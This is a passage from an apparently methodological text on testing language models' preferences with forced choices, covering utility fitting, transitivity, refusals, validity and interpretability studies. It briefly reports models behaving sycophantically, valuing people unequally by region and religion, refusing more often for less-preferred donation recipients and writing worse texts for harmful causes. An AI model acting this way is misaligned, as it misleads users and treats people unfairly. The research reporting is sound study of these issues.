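The average order term is 0.769. When the course comes first, the fitted log odds for the course against visits are therefore $0.792 + 0.207 + 0.769 = 1.768$. This is a probability of 85.4 per cent, close to the observed 17 out of 20. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood in software would weight the pairs slightly differently but give a similar result.

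Thurstone's model replaces the logistic curve with the normal one. In its general form every option has a mean $\mu$ and its own spread $\sigma$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. With equal spreads, the two models fit almost equally well and differ mainly in the unit of the scale. Separate spreads allow for an option that the model judges erratically, so that its comparisons stay closer to even than its mean suggests.

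#### How Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues used this general form to rank 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", for 23 models. Each prompt describes two outcomes and asks which state of the world the model would prefer, with A or B as the only permitted answers. For most experiments they asked each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, in both orders, and combined the counts. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so comparing them all would take almost 2.5 million calls per model. They chose pairs adaptively instead:

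1. Start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit the Thurstone model to the answers.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, find those whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far.
3. Ask a batch of these pairs, relaxing the limits or adding random pairs if too few qualify.
4. Refit the model and repeat from step 2.

This procedure was more accurate than random selection for the same number of calls. Changing the temperature hardly affected the results, and the fitted means correlated above 0.99 in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In GPT-4o, the number of draws mattered more.

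As an optional last step, researchers can treat the fitted model's confident predictions for unasked pairs as data and fit the model once more. They should report whether they did this, because these predictions agree with the model by construction and can't count as evidence for it.

### Checking that a single scale fits

A fitting program will return scores even when no ranking exists. If a model prefers the course to visits, visits to hours, and hours to the course, each 80 per cent of the time, all three scores are equal and the fit predicts an even split for every pair. The tester therefore needs to look for such cycles and check the fit on pairs that were not used to fit the scores.

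A model that picks at random produces cycles in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of majorities among three options are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found a cycle probability below 1 per cent in the largest models. A count of cycles does not distinguish a narrow reversal from a complete one, but the content gaps in the library example allow a finer check. The first two gaps add up to 1.31, and the direct comparison of the course with longer hours gave 1.41. The difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.7, so the choices fit a single scale, although a check with 40 draws per pair would also miss a fairly serious violation.

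*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of measure on models that judge other models' replies. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4 per cent of instructions when at least the second and third of three competing models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5 per cent when all three were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21 to 23 per cent throughout, not far from random. Position bias explained only part of the non-transitivity, and the cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions.

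The violations still affected rankings made by comparing every model with a single baseline. GPT-4o ranked above an earlier GPT-4 version when Llama 3 70B was the baseline, but below it when Claude 3 Opus was. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. Both judges are now old, so their violation rates are out of date, but any judge whose verdicts aren't transitive could produce rankings that depend on the baseline.

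To measure held-out accuracy, the tester fits the scores on some pairs and counts how often they predict the majority choice in the rest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the utility fits with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on religions, animal species, countries and policies. Accuracy in the 28 fits ranged from 0.889 to 1.000, with a mean of 0.944, so all passed the threshold of 0.85.

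High accuracy means that one ranking summarises the choices well, but the ranking may not reflect the property the tester meant to measure. Three of the four sets described numbers of lives saved, and if those numbers differed between options, the rule "choose the option that saves more lives" might predict many of the choices. A tester should report how well such a simple rule does on the same pairs. Accuracy also depends on how the held-out pairs were selected, because adaptively chosen pairs are close in the ranking and therefore harder to predict than random ones.

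Transitivity is equally weak evidence on its own. If a tester always lists the options in alphabetical order, a model that always answers A will produce an alphabetical ranking with no cycles. Asking each question in both orders turns that ranking into a set of ties.

### Refusals and parsing errors

There are three common ways to handle refusals. Dropping them assumes that the model would have split those draws in the same way as the rest. Assigning half to each option pulls the result towards 50 per cent. Counting them as a third outcome requires no assumption about what the model would have picked, and is the best default. In the earlier example with 60 cautious picks, 20 bold ones and 20 refusals, the cautious share is 75 per cent if refusals are dropped, 70 per cent if they are split and 60 per cent if they are counted as a third outcome.

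Dropping refusals can also leave more answers from one order than the other. Suppose a model picks X on 18 of 20 draws when X comes first, but when X comes second it refuses 10 of 20 draws and picks X on 6 of the rest. Pooling the valid answers gives 80 per cent, whereas averaging the rates for the two orders gives 75. Won and colleagues dropped Opus 4.8's 74 refusals but kept the dilemmas, recalculating each one's rate from its remaining draws. This can leave some dilemmas with few answers. After the team excluded refusals and hedges, one of Haiku 4.5's dilemmas had only 13 valid draws, with a standard error of up to 14 percentage points.

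The tester can repeat a call that times out, because a timeout is a technical failure. But asking again after a refusal until the model picks a letter has the same effect as dropping the refusal, and it also hides how often the model refused.

The program that extracts the letter also needs testing. The program that miscounted Haiku's refusals accepted any A or B in a reply, even in an error message from the service. Won and colleagues' stricter rule counts a reply only if it begins with one of the letters, which removed 40 of Haiku's 719 draws and raised its concentration from 0.73 to 0.77. This rule could still count an English refusal that starts "A single letter would..." as an A. Requiring the letter to stand alone or come before a punctuation mark avoids that error. The tester should also read a sample of each model's replies, including every reply the program rejects.

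### What to decide before the first call

A tester who tries several wordings, temperatures and rules for refusals can usually find a combination that gives a striking result. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues, who re-evaluated studies that used language models to label texts. Labels from state-of-the-art models led to wrong conclusions for 31 per cent of the hypotheses tested as the choice of model and prompt varied. Deliberately selecting the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 per cent of the significant effects.

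Researchers can guard against false findings by writing down in advance the items, wordings, number of draws, settings, scoring rule, exclusions, main analysis and the smallest preference that would matter. The number of draws should then stay fixed, because adding draws until a result becomes significant makes false findings more likely.

Testing many items creates a similar problem. With 18 independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real preferences, the chance of at least one false finding is 60 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 40 draws per item, one option needs at least 27 picks to be significant when a single item is tested, and at least 30 when 18 items are tested. Zhou and Ackerman applied this correction across the 28 combinations of model and task in their behavioural experiments.

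Comparing models with each other multiplies the number of tests further, since nine models form 36 pairs. Generalising from a few models to all language models is riskier still. *GYROval* notes that standard methods applied to panels of 11 to 20 models give false positives in 8 to 12 per cent of tests instead of the nominal 5.

### What others need in order to repeat the test

- The exact model identifier, the dates of collection, the access route and the version of any client program. An automatic update during Won and colleagues' data collection caused two failures.
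- The system message, reasoning settings and token limit. Won and colleagues treat limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens as different conditions and don't merge the results.
- The temperature, or a statement that the provider fixed it.
- Every item in full, with its wordings, language, labels and orders, and which option counts as showing the property.
- The number of draws per item and order, and whether each had a fresh context.
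- The scoring rule, with counts of valid answers, refusals and technical failures for each item and order.
- Results for each order as well as the average, with margins that specify whether they apply to these items or to new ones.
- For a scale, the formula, the method of choosing pairs, the accuracy on held-out pairs and the number of cycles.
- The decisions made in advance, any later changes, and the number of tests.
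- The raw replies and the analysis script.

With a closed model, nobody can reproduce the individual draws, even from a complete record. The overall pattern should recur, however, and repeating one condition after a week or so is an easy way to check. When Won and colleagues did this with Opus 4.8 after eight days, the share of draws on which the model reasoned rose from 18 to 21 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

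## Checking whether choices predict other behaviour

Suppose a model picks the broad course in the library item on 80 per cent of draws, in both orders, in four wordings and again a week later. The result is *reliable*, because the same test keeps giving the same answer. But repeating the test can't show whether the model favours breadth anywhere else, which is a question of construct validity. *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a clinical thermometer that shows its maximum every time it is put in boiling water, which reveals little about how hot the water is.

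Reliability still matters, because it limits how much validity a tester can demonstrate. If $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of a score (the share of its variation that isn't random error), its correlation with any other measure obeys

$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}}$$

If one measure has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with another can't exceed 0.63, even if the other is free of error. A weak correlation between choices and behaviour may therefore mean only that one of them was measured badly.

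Three kinds of evidence bear on validity. *Convergent* evidence is agreement with other measures of the same thing. For the library item, the model's choice could be compared with its ranking of several uses of the money. *Discriminant* evidence is a weak correlation with measures of something else, such as a tendency to favour high numbers. *Predictive* evidence is agreement with behaviour outside the test, such as how the model divides a budget when a user asks for help.

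Discriminant evidence is especially important when a study compares many models, because two unrelated tests could correlate across models if both mainly track model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that statistical models borrowed from human ability testing often extract "capabilities" that have this problem.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

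Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model writes better when success would bring about an outcome it prefers. They started from the fitted utilities described earlier, which predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. For each of the seven models, they paired outcomes from the top third of its ranking with outcomes from the bottom third. The model then did the same writing task twice, with prompts that differed only in the outcome.

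The four tasks were an essay, a grant-proposal abstract, a report on a technical incident and a translation from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund the outcome if the model's text won. Three other models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and could declare a tie. The team used the same procedure for three other contrasts.

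| First prompt | Second prompt | First text wins (ties excluded) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

Preferred outcomes had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort had a clear effect in 25 of them. The judges declared ties in more than half of the 8,400 pairs that tested preferences. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate falls from 51.2 per cent to about 50.6.

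Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. One was that the gaps in utility were too small to matter, but larger gaps didn't reliably produce more wins. Letting the models reason before writing the essay also made no difference. The models could have written better essays, because the appeal for effort improved on a baseline prompt, while preferred outcomes did not (a win rate of 48.6 per cent). The prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better texts than a competition with nothing at stake.

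This is good evidence that the preferences don't act as incentives for these models on these tasks, though cost kept the team from testing the newest frontier models. The evidence that the preferences have no effect at all is much weaker. A doctor may think one charity far better than another and still treat patients equally well whichever one the hospital supports. A model trained to do every task properly might behave the same way. Most prompts also told the model to focus solely on the topic, so a model that ignored the sponsor was arguably following instructions.

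The result for harmful causes complicates this defence, because the promised outcome did affect the writing in that case. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before the analysis. The poorer texts may be a milder form of refusal. But the team didn't use the models' own utilities to choose these causes, so the causes might also have much lower utility than any outcome in the main experiment. Measuring their utilities on the same scale would help to distinguish the two explanations. If they fall among the ordinary dispreferred outcomes, low utility alone can't explain the drop in quality.

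### Advice, refusals and task performance

Preferences have a more obvious role when a user asks for a recommendation. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 possible donation recipients. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times, with the order counterbalanced. The team converted the picks into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses.

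As a second measure, each model ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. The models could also sort the names alphabetically almost without error, and that order was unrelated to their preferences. The study therefore has convergent evidence and a simple form of discriminant evidence before any test of behaviour.

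In separate queries, the models advised a user which of two recipients to support. The ranking implied by this advice correlated with the preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. However, "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question when the pairs are the same, so this result is closer to agreement between two measures than to a prediction. The models were also told that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences. The correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91 when the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, which is a less similar task.

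The refusals are less open to the objection that they only repeat the original question. Slama and colleagues repeated each donation query until the model gave a valid answer, up to 100 times. All five models took more attempts to answer for less-preferred recipients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing, calling the donation a personal decision in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals about the most-preferred recipients, compared with 51 to 61 per cent for the least-preferred. The correlation doesn't prove that preferences cause refusals, because controversy about an organisation might cause both the low ranking and the refusals.

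The models' preferences between recipients had small and inconsistent effects on performance. The models answered yes/no questions about short passages, and each prompt said that correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, but in one of them accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred. A third model tended to be less accurate when it preferred the recipient, and two showed no clear relationship. On 53 tasks for general assistants and 16 computer-security challenges, no model showed an effect, although the sample was too small to detect a slight effect.

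Together, the two studies suggest that models' preferences affect their behaviour when the user is asking about the preferred thing, but have little effect when it is only a reward for doing something else. The lack of an incentive effect is thus only limited reassurance about unwanted preferences. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post on the writing experiment, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims above Christians. Such a ranking could affect a model's advice on where to send aid, even if the model doesn't write better essays when a preferred outcome is the reward. Neither study tested this, which would be a natural next experiment.

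### Associations, self-descriptions and choices

Andric compared three measures of altruism in 24 models. The first was an adaptation of the implicit association test, which in people uses reaction times to measure how closely two ideas are linked. Models have no comparable reaction times, so they sorted 32 words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" and "other-interest". For the second, the models described themselves by rating 15 statements from 1 to 7. The third was the set of 17 forced choices described earlier, which Andric treats as behaviour.

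The average association score was 0.87 out of 1. The self-descriptions averaged 5.65, or 77.5 per cent of the way up the scale, and the models made the generous choice 65.6 per cent of the time. Across the 24 models, choices correlated with associations at 0.22 (95 per cent interval −0.19 to 0.57) and with self-descriptions at 0.36 (−0.04 to 0.66). Andric concludes that associations don't predict behaviour and that models overestimate their own altruism by 12 percentage points.

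Neither conclusion is secure, because the intervals include both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Many models also scored close to the maximum on the word test, which leaves too little variation to measure a correlation well. Knowing that "generous" describes concern for others is also mostly a matter of vocabulary. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites a clearer example of a gap between word associations and behaviour. GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs in a word task, but didn't systematically favour men when selecting people for those jobs.

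Seventeen scenarios are also too few to place a model precisely. Each model answered every scenario three times at a temperature of 0.1, so the repeats probably added little information. A rate of 65.6 per cent from 17 scenarios has a standard error of up to 11.5 points as an estimate of how a model would choose in new scenarios, while the standard deviation between models was only 8.8 points. Using the same scenarios for every model removes some of this error from the comparison, but not necessarily most of it. The number of scenarios may be even smaller, because most of the published rates are fractions of 48 answers instead of the stated 51.

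The 12-point gap compares different quantities, since 77.5 per cent of a rating scale isn't the same as 77.5 per cent of choices. A tendency to agree could also produce the whole gap. Agreement counts as altruism in 12 of the 15 statements and against it in the other three, so shifting every answer $b$ points towards agreement raises the average by $(12-3)b/15 = 0.6b$. A shift of 1.2 points on the seven-point scale would raise the self-description by 0.72 points, which is 12 per cent of the scale's range.

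Andric treats forced choices as the behaviour that the other measures should predict, whereas the studies of incentives and donations use forced choices to predict other behaviour. A letter chosen in an imaginary scenario can be used either way, but it is a weak substitute for actual behaviour. In Andric's scenarios the model advises a friend, so it gives up nothing by recommending generosity.

### Specific questions and separate conversations

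Broad questions predict specific actions poorly even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual correlation between a personality trait and a particular behaviour at no more than about 0.20, compared with about 0.47 for stated intentions. The team compared both kinds of question in 11 models. One questionnaire covered general traits, such as caution. The other, based on the *theory of planned behaviour*, covered one action in one setting, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular card game.

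These questions used rating scales, but the design is just as useful for forced choices. The team ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and instructions and checked whether its answers and behaviour changed together. Answers to the trait questionnaire predicted almost nothing about behaviour. The table shows the results for the specific questions.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
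|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

In the sycophancy test, the models' descriptions of themselves were fairly consistent between conversations, but their sycophantic behaviour in one conversation was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. While the questionnaire was still in the context, it influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-description and behaviour across separate conversations. Testers should therefore measure choices and behaviour in separate conversations, as the donation study did.

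A fourth task measured stereotyped word associations, and the correlation was strong but negative (−0.59 in one conversation, −0.66 in two). The more strongly a model stated that it would sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. Answers can therefore predict the opposite of the behaviour they describe, so a tester needs to check the direction of a correlation as well as its size.

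Choices in a fixed format may not predict a model's other choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment, separately from standard one-off decisions and from strategic games. Both weights were higher in the one-off decisions, and the difference was large for the environment. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both settings.

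A model may act less generously in a game because it expects less cooperation from the other player. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, offer a way to separate expectations from preferences. They ask the model how probable it thinks each possibility is and what it would decide, then work out which costs would best explain the decisions given those probabilities. A tester who wants to predict decisions under uncertainty should collect both the probability estimates and the decisions.

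### Does forcing a choice create the opinion?

A model that has to answer A or B will usually pick one, even if it would never have taken a side unprompted. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues raised this objection in *Political compass or spinning arrow?* (2024), a study of a political questionnaire that many researchers had given to models. Models answered differently when free to reply in their own words, and their forced answers depended on how the prompt enforced the choice. The models they tested are now several generations old.

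Newer comparisons give mixed results. Slama and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that models moved away from protective values and towards personal ones in open-ended conversations. But in the moral judgments Huang and colleagues collected, letter answers agreed closely with answers in free sentences. Both answered the same question about Finn, so they were unlikely to differ much. Agreement probably falls as the open task becomes less like the forced one, though nobody has yet systematically varied how similar the tasks are while using the same items.

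The donation study also provides evidence that forcing a choice does not create the preference. To get picks in the main experiment, the team made the models begin their replies with a statement of compliance. Without it, one model refused so often that 37 per cent of its queries produced no valid answer in 100 attempts. Yet the forced picks predicted which recipients drew the most refusals when the models were free to refuse. There would be no reason to expect this if the models had invented their preferences on the spot. The format may still exaggerate how willing a model is to act on a preference, since a user who got a refusal would never have seen the pick.

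Defenders of the format can also reply that some real decisions are forced choices, such as when a program selects one of two applicants for a single place or a model picks the better of two summaries. In these cases the test samples the behaviour itself, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have volunteered an opinion. The reply is sound where the real task has the same options and information as the test, but weaker for an assistant or agent that can ask a question, suggest a compromise or leave the decision to a person. The results from strategic games are another reason for caution, because the preferences didn't carry over even though the options were fixed.

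A tester can measure the difference by running the library item as an open request for advice. Suppose the model chooses breadth in 80 per cent of forced-choice runs. Of 100 open replies, 30 recommend breadth, 10 recommend depth, and 60 discuss both or propose a mixture. Among the replies that take a side, 75 per cent favour breadth, which is close to the forced-choice result. But most users would have received no recommendation for either one, so the tester should report the 60 replies alongside the 75 per cent.

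### Human tests or tests made for AI

Many of these measures come from human psychology, and researchers disagree about whether to keep using them. *Position* (2025), whose subtitle begins "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests", argues that such tests are calibrated to a particular population. On this view, reading a model's score as a human-like trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing the score describes. The paper calls for tests designed specifically for AI.

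Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, accepts much of that criticism but would allow adapted human tests under certain conditions. The researcher first has to redefine the trait for a model. Conscientiousness in people involves effortful self-discipline, but in a model it might mean well-organised replies and close attention to instructions. The items should then describe concrete situations with observable responses, in new wording that the model can't have memorised.

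Lin's next step is to check whether the score is reliable across repeated runs, equivalent wordings and technical settings, and only then to check what it means. Comparing a model's average with a human average also requires evidence of *measurement invariance*, meaning that the same answer indicates the same level of the trait in both groups. Until researchers have that evidence, Lin recommends naming the score after the behaviour, for example "response-organization tendency" instead of "conscientiousness".

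Freiesleben (2026) gives a stronger defence of using human theory in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. A *nomological network* is a map of how a property should relate to other properties and to observable performance. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and with success at logic puzzles. Freiesleben would start from the human map, because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, and then revise it where models differ. The argument is about capabilities, and psychology's maps of preferences may transfer less well.

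Researchers disagree about what makes a test valid. On a view associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the property it measures exists in the model and causes the scores. *From Prompts to Constructs* treats this requirement as especially important for language models, whereas Freiesleben considers it too demanding and relies on the pattern of relationships between the scores and other measures. Correlations with behaviour can meet Freiesleben's standard, but Borsboom's also requires evidence about what happens inside the model.

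The results so far suggest that a test's origin matters less than how closely it matches the behaviour in question. The trait questionnaire and the questions about planned behaviour both come from human psychology, but only the questions about planned behaviour predicted anything. Two adaptations of the implicit association test also differed greatly in how well they predicted behaviour. Andric's had no clear relationship with altruistic choices, while one by Ma and colleagues, in *From Prompts to Constructs*, correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote.

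Tests made for AI can also fail to predict other behaviour. Researchers developed the utility rankings for language models, and the rankings predicted held-out choices very well but not the quality of the models' writing. A new test therefore needs the same evidence as a borrowed one, and its name should describe only what that evidence supports. If the library item predicts only how a model divides budgets, "budget spreading" is a better name for the score than "egalitarianism".

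## Inferring internal processing from choices

A model may pick the same options when their order is switched and the wording changes, and its picks may even predict how it divides a budget. Such choices still rarely show how the model made them, because very different processes can produce the same answers. A tester might propose, for example, that the model weighs the benefits of each option. Borsboom's causal standard of validity requires an explanation of this kind. New items can rule out some of the possible processes, but usually not all.

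### Three processes behind the same answers

A hypothetical published test has twenty dilemmas about charity. In one, the options are to "lend a helping hand to 40 fishing families" or "assist 10 farming families" for the same money. In every dilemma, the option that helps the larger group has the more familiar phrase and is the published answer. Three hypothetical programs take the test. The first estimates how much good each option does and picks the better one. The second picks the option with the more familiar phrase. The third repeats the published answer if it recognises the scenario and guesses if the scenario is new.

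All three programs score 20 out of 20 in both orders, with any labels, and however often the tester repeats the questions. The tester can tell them apart with two kinds of new item.

| Item | Weighing benefits | Matching phrases | Recalling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published item | 40 fishing families | 40 fishing families | 40 fishing families |
| New scenario, familiar phrase on the smaller group | Larger group | Smaller group | Guess |
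| Published scenario, group sizes exchanged, both options worded "assist" | 40 farming families | Guess | 10 fishing families |

A model that picks the larger group every time isn't relying only on phrases or recall, but it may simply prefer the higher number rather than weigh benefits. The tester can check for this by restating the figures, as with the library item. Some other shortcut will still fit the enlarged set of items, just as simple repetition fits the QQ equality. A real model may also mix processes, recalling familiar scenarios and weighing new ones.

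A model could plausibly favour an option just because it contains a familiar phrase. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs such as "men and women", where both orders are grammatical but one is more common. It compares the probabilities from six open models with counts from large collections of web text in eight languages. The models generally favoured the more common order, especially for strongly fixed pairs, but they matched the strength of the preference less well.

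Animal research shows how intervening on the brain can separate two explanations that predict the same behaviour. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes the case of learned helplessness. Dogs that had received electric shocks they couldn't stop later failed to escape shocks they could have stopped. One theory held that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. The other held that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. For decades, both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Researchers then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were able to stop the shocks. The next day these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second theory predicts.

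### Why failure is ambiguous too

Linguists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, how it shows on a particular occasion. A model can perform badly because the test requires something besides the ability under study, as Pasternak's smaller models did when a prompt asked them to choose a sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from tests of false belief, which check whether the respondent can predict what a misinformed person will do. A model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability.

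Prompt order can cause this kind of failure. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if the options come before a passage, the model processes them without any information from the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested the effect of this in 21 models on four datasets. With the passage first, blocking the connection from the options to the passage lowered average accuracy by 26.8 points, to 42.5 per cent. With the options first, repeating them after the passage improved accuracy, although it added no new information. A tester who put the options first could wrongly conclude from poor results that the models couldn't understand the passage.

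Some linguists doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. People find sentences harder to understand as more clauses are nested inside one another, and the usual explanation is limited memory, not a lack of grammatical knowledge. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how current models handle such sentences. This counts against a human-like split, but it doesn't explain why the same model does better when the order of the prompt gives it access to the information it needs.

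Success is also ambiguous, because a system can do well through a shortcut that works only under the conditions of the test (*Representation in large language models*, 2025). Paired questions can expose such shortcuts. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on two versions of problems about chains of "in front of" and "behind". With chains of length 4, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.3 per cent accuracy. At length 1,024 its accuracy was 73.1 per cent, but it got both versions right in only 56.8 per cent of pairs, exactly one right in 32.7 per cent and both wrong in 10.5 per cent. Agreement between versions isn't enough either, because weak models sometimes gave the same wrong answer twice.

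These results fit an ability that weakens with length better than one that is simply present or absent. A tester who suspects a hidden ability should change the format and keep the problem the same, and one who suspects a shortcut should do the reverse.

### From the chosen option to the letter

Researchers can also look inside an open model. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a simple statistical model trained to predict something from the activations, such as which option is right. If the probe predicts accurately on new questions, the activations contain that information, but the language model might not use it.

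*Activation patching* tests whether it does. The researcher runs the model on two prompts with different answers, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer moves towards the first. A common score is

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's raw score for the first prompt's answer in each run. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the first answer's score completely.

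Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, applied both methods to two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, which answered four-option school science questions. The researchers trained probes to identify the right option from activations at several points, including the line break after the last option and the opening bracket just before the answer letter. They then shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, so that the first option might be labelled D, and applied the probes without retraining them.

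| Where the probe reads | The right option's place in the list | The right option's new letter |
|---|---|---|
| After the last option | Readable in middle layers | Not readable |
| Just before the answer | Mostly lost | Readable in late layers, with accuracy near the ceiling |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option and later attach its letter. The early signal identifies the option by its place in the list, so it doesn't record the option's meaning.

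Patching supports only part of this account. When the team patched the position after the last option, where a signal identifies the winner, the answer hardly changed. The same patch at the bracket before the letter fully restored the first answer's score and sometimes overshot it. The early signal may need converting into another form before it affects the answer, or it may be a by-product that the model never uses.

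Another experiment gives better evidence that a model's early processing of individual options influences the letter it chooses. The line break after each option carries a signal that marks the option as right or wrong. Wong and colleagues swapped the letters so that the original answer letter belonged to a wrong option, then edited that option's signal to mark it as right. This restored 87 per cent of the original letter's score in Llama and 45 per cent in Qwen.

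If a model selects an option and attaches a letter in separate steps, it might select the right option and then attach the wrong letter. Letter lock could also arise at the second step, with the model favouring one option internally but always writing B. Wong and colleagues didn't study position bias or trace individual errors, so the frequency of such mistakes is unknown. A tester without access to activations can ask for the option's text in a separate run. If the text is right where the letter was wrong, the error more likely arose in attaching the letter than in selecting the option.

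### Attention heads that route the choice

Information about an option has to reach the position where the model produces its answer. *Attention heads* move information from earlier tokens to later ones. One part of each head determines which tokens it reads, and another determines what it passes on.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved when a misleading passage changes a model's answer. They tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families on four-option factual questions that all the models answered correctly without the passage. They then studied the cases where the passage made a model switch to the answer it promoted. In these cases, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from the run without the passage. Replacing most components' outputs made almost no difference, but replacing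 those of a few heads in the middle layers restored much of the probability of the right answer.

These "decision heads" appear to copy an option instead of determining which is right. In Llama 3, replacing the full output of the most important head raised the right answer's probability by 47.3 percentage points on average. Replacing only its attention pattern, so that it read from the same places as before but passed on information from the misleading run, raised it by 42.1 points. Most of the head's harmful effect therefore came from reading the wrong option.

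Sun and colleagues also found a single direction in the activations at the option tokens that controls which option the heads read. Increasing an option's value along this direction made the model choose it more often, while random changes had almost no effect. Earlier heads set this value partly by reading keywords in the misleading passage.

Choices alone can't provide this kind of causal detail. A keyword can change the answer by redirecting a few attention heads, even when the model still has the knowledge to answer correctly. However, finding the heads that copy the choice doesn't show how the model evaluated the options. Sun and colleagues tested only multiple-choice tasks, so models might produce free answers through a different mechanism. Labels may also matter. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* found that, in a model that handles images and text,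 the attention of similar copying heads varied with the symbols attached to the options.

Interventions need controls just as questions do. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) intervened on five attention heads that seemed important for a copying task. The effect was 0.412 on a log-probability scale, compared with an average of 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But the five heads also affected an arithmetic task, and the difference between their effects on the two tasks, 0.139, was within the range for random heads. The experiment showed that the heads mattered for copying, but not that they were specialised for it.

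### A direction that predicts and moves preferences

In the studies of science questions and misleading passages, each question had a right answer. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, instead looked for an internal counterpart of preference. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, maths problems and harmful requests. The team used these choices to fit a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done with outcomes.

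They then trained a probe to predict the utility $\mu$ of a task from the activations $x$ at the end of its prompt:

$$\hat\mu = w^{\top}x + b$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and a task whose activations lie further along it gets a higher predicted utility. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted utilities and those from a separate set of choices was about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. It was still 0.83 and 0.87, respectively, when the tasks came from topics not in the probe's training data.

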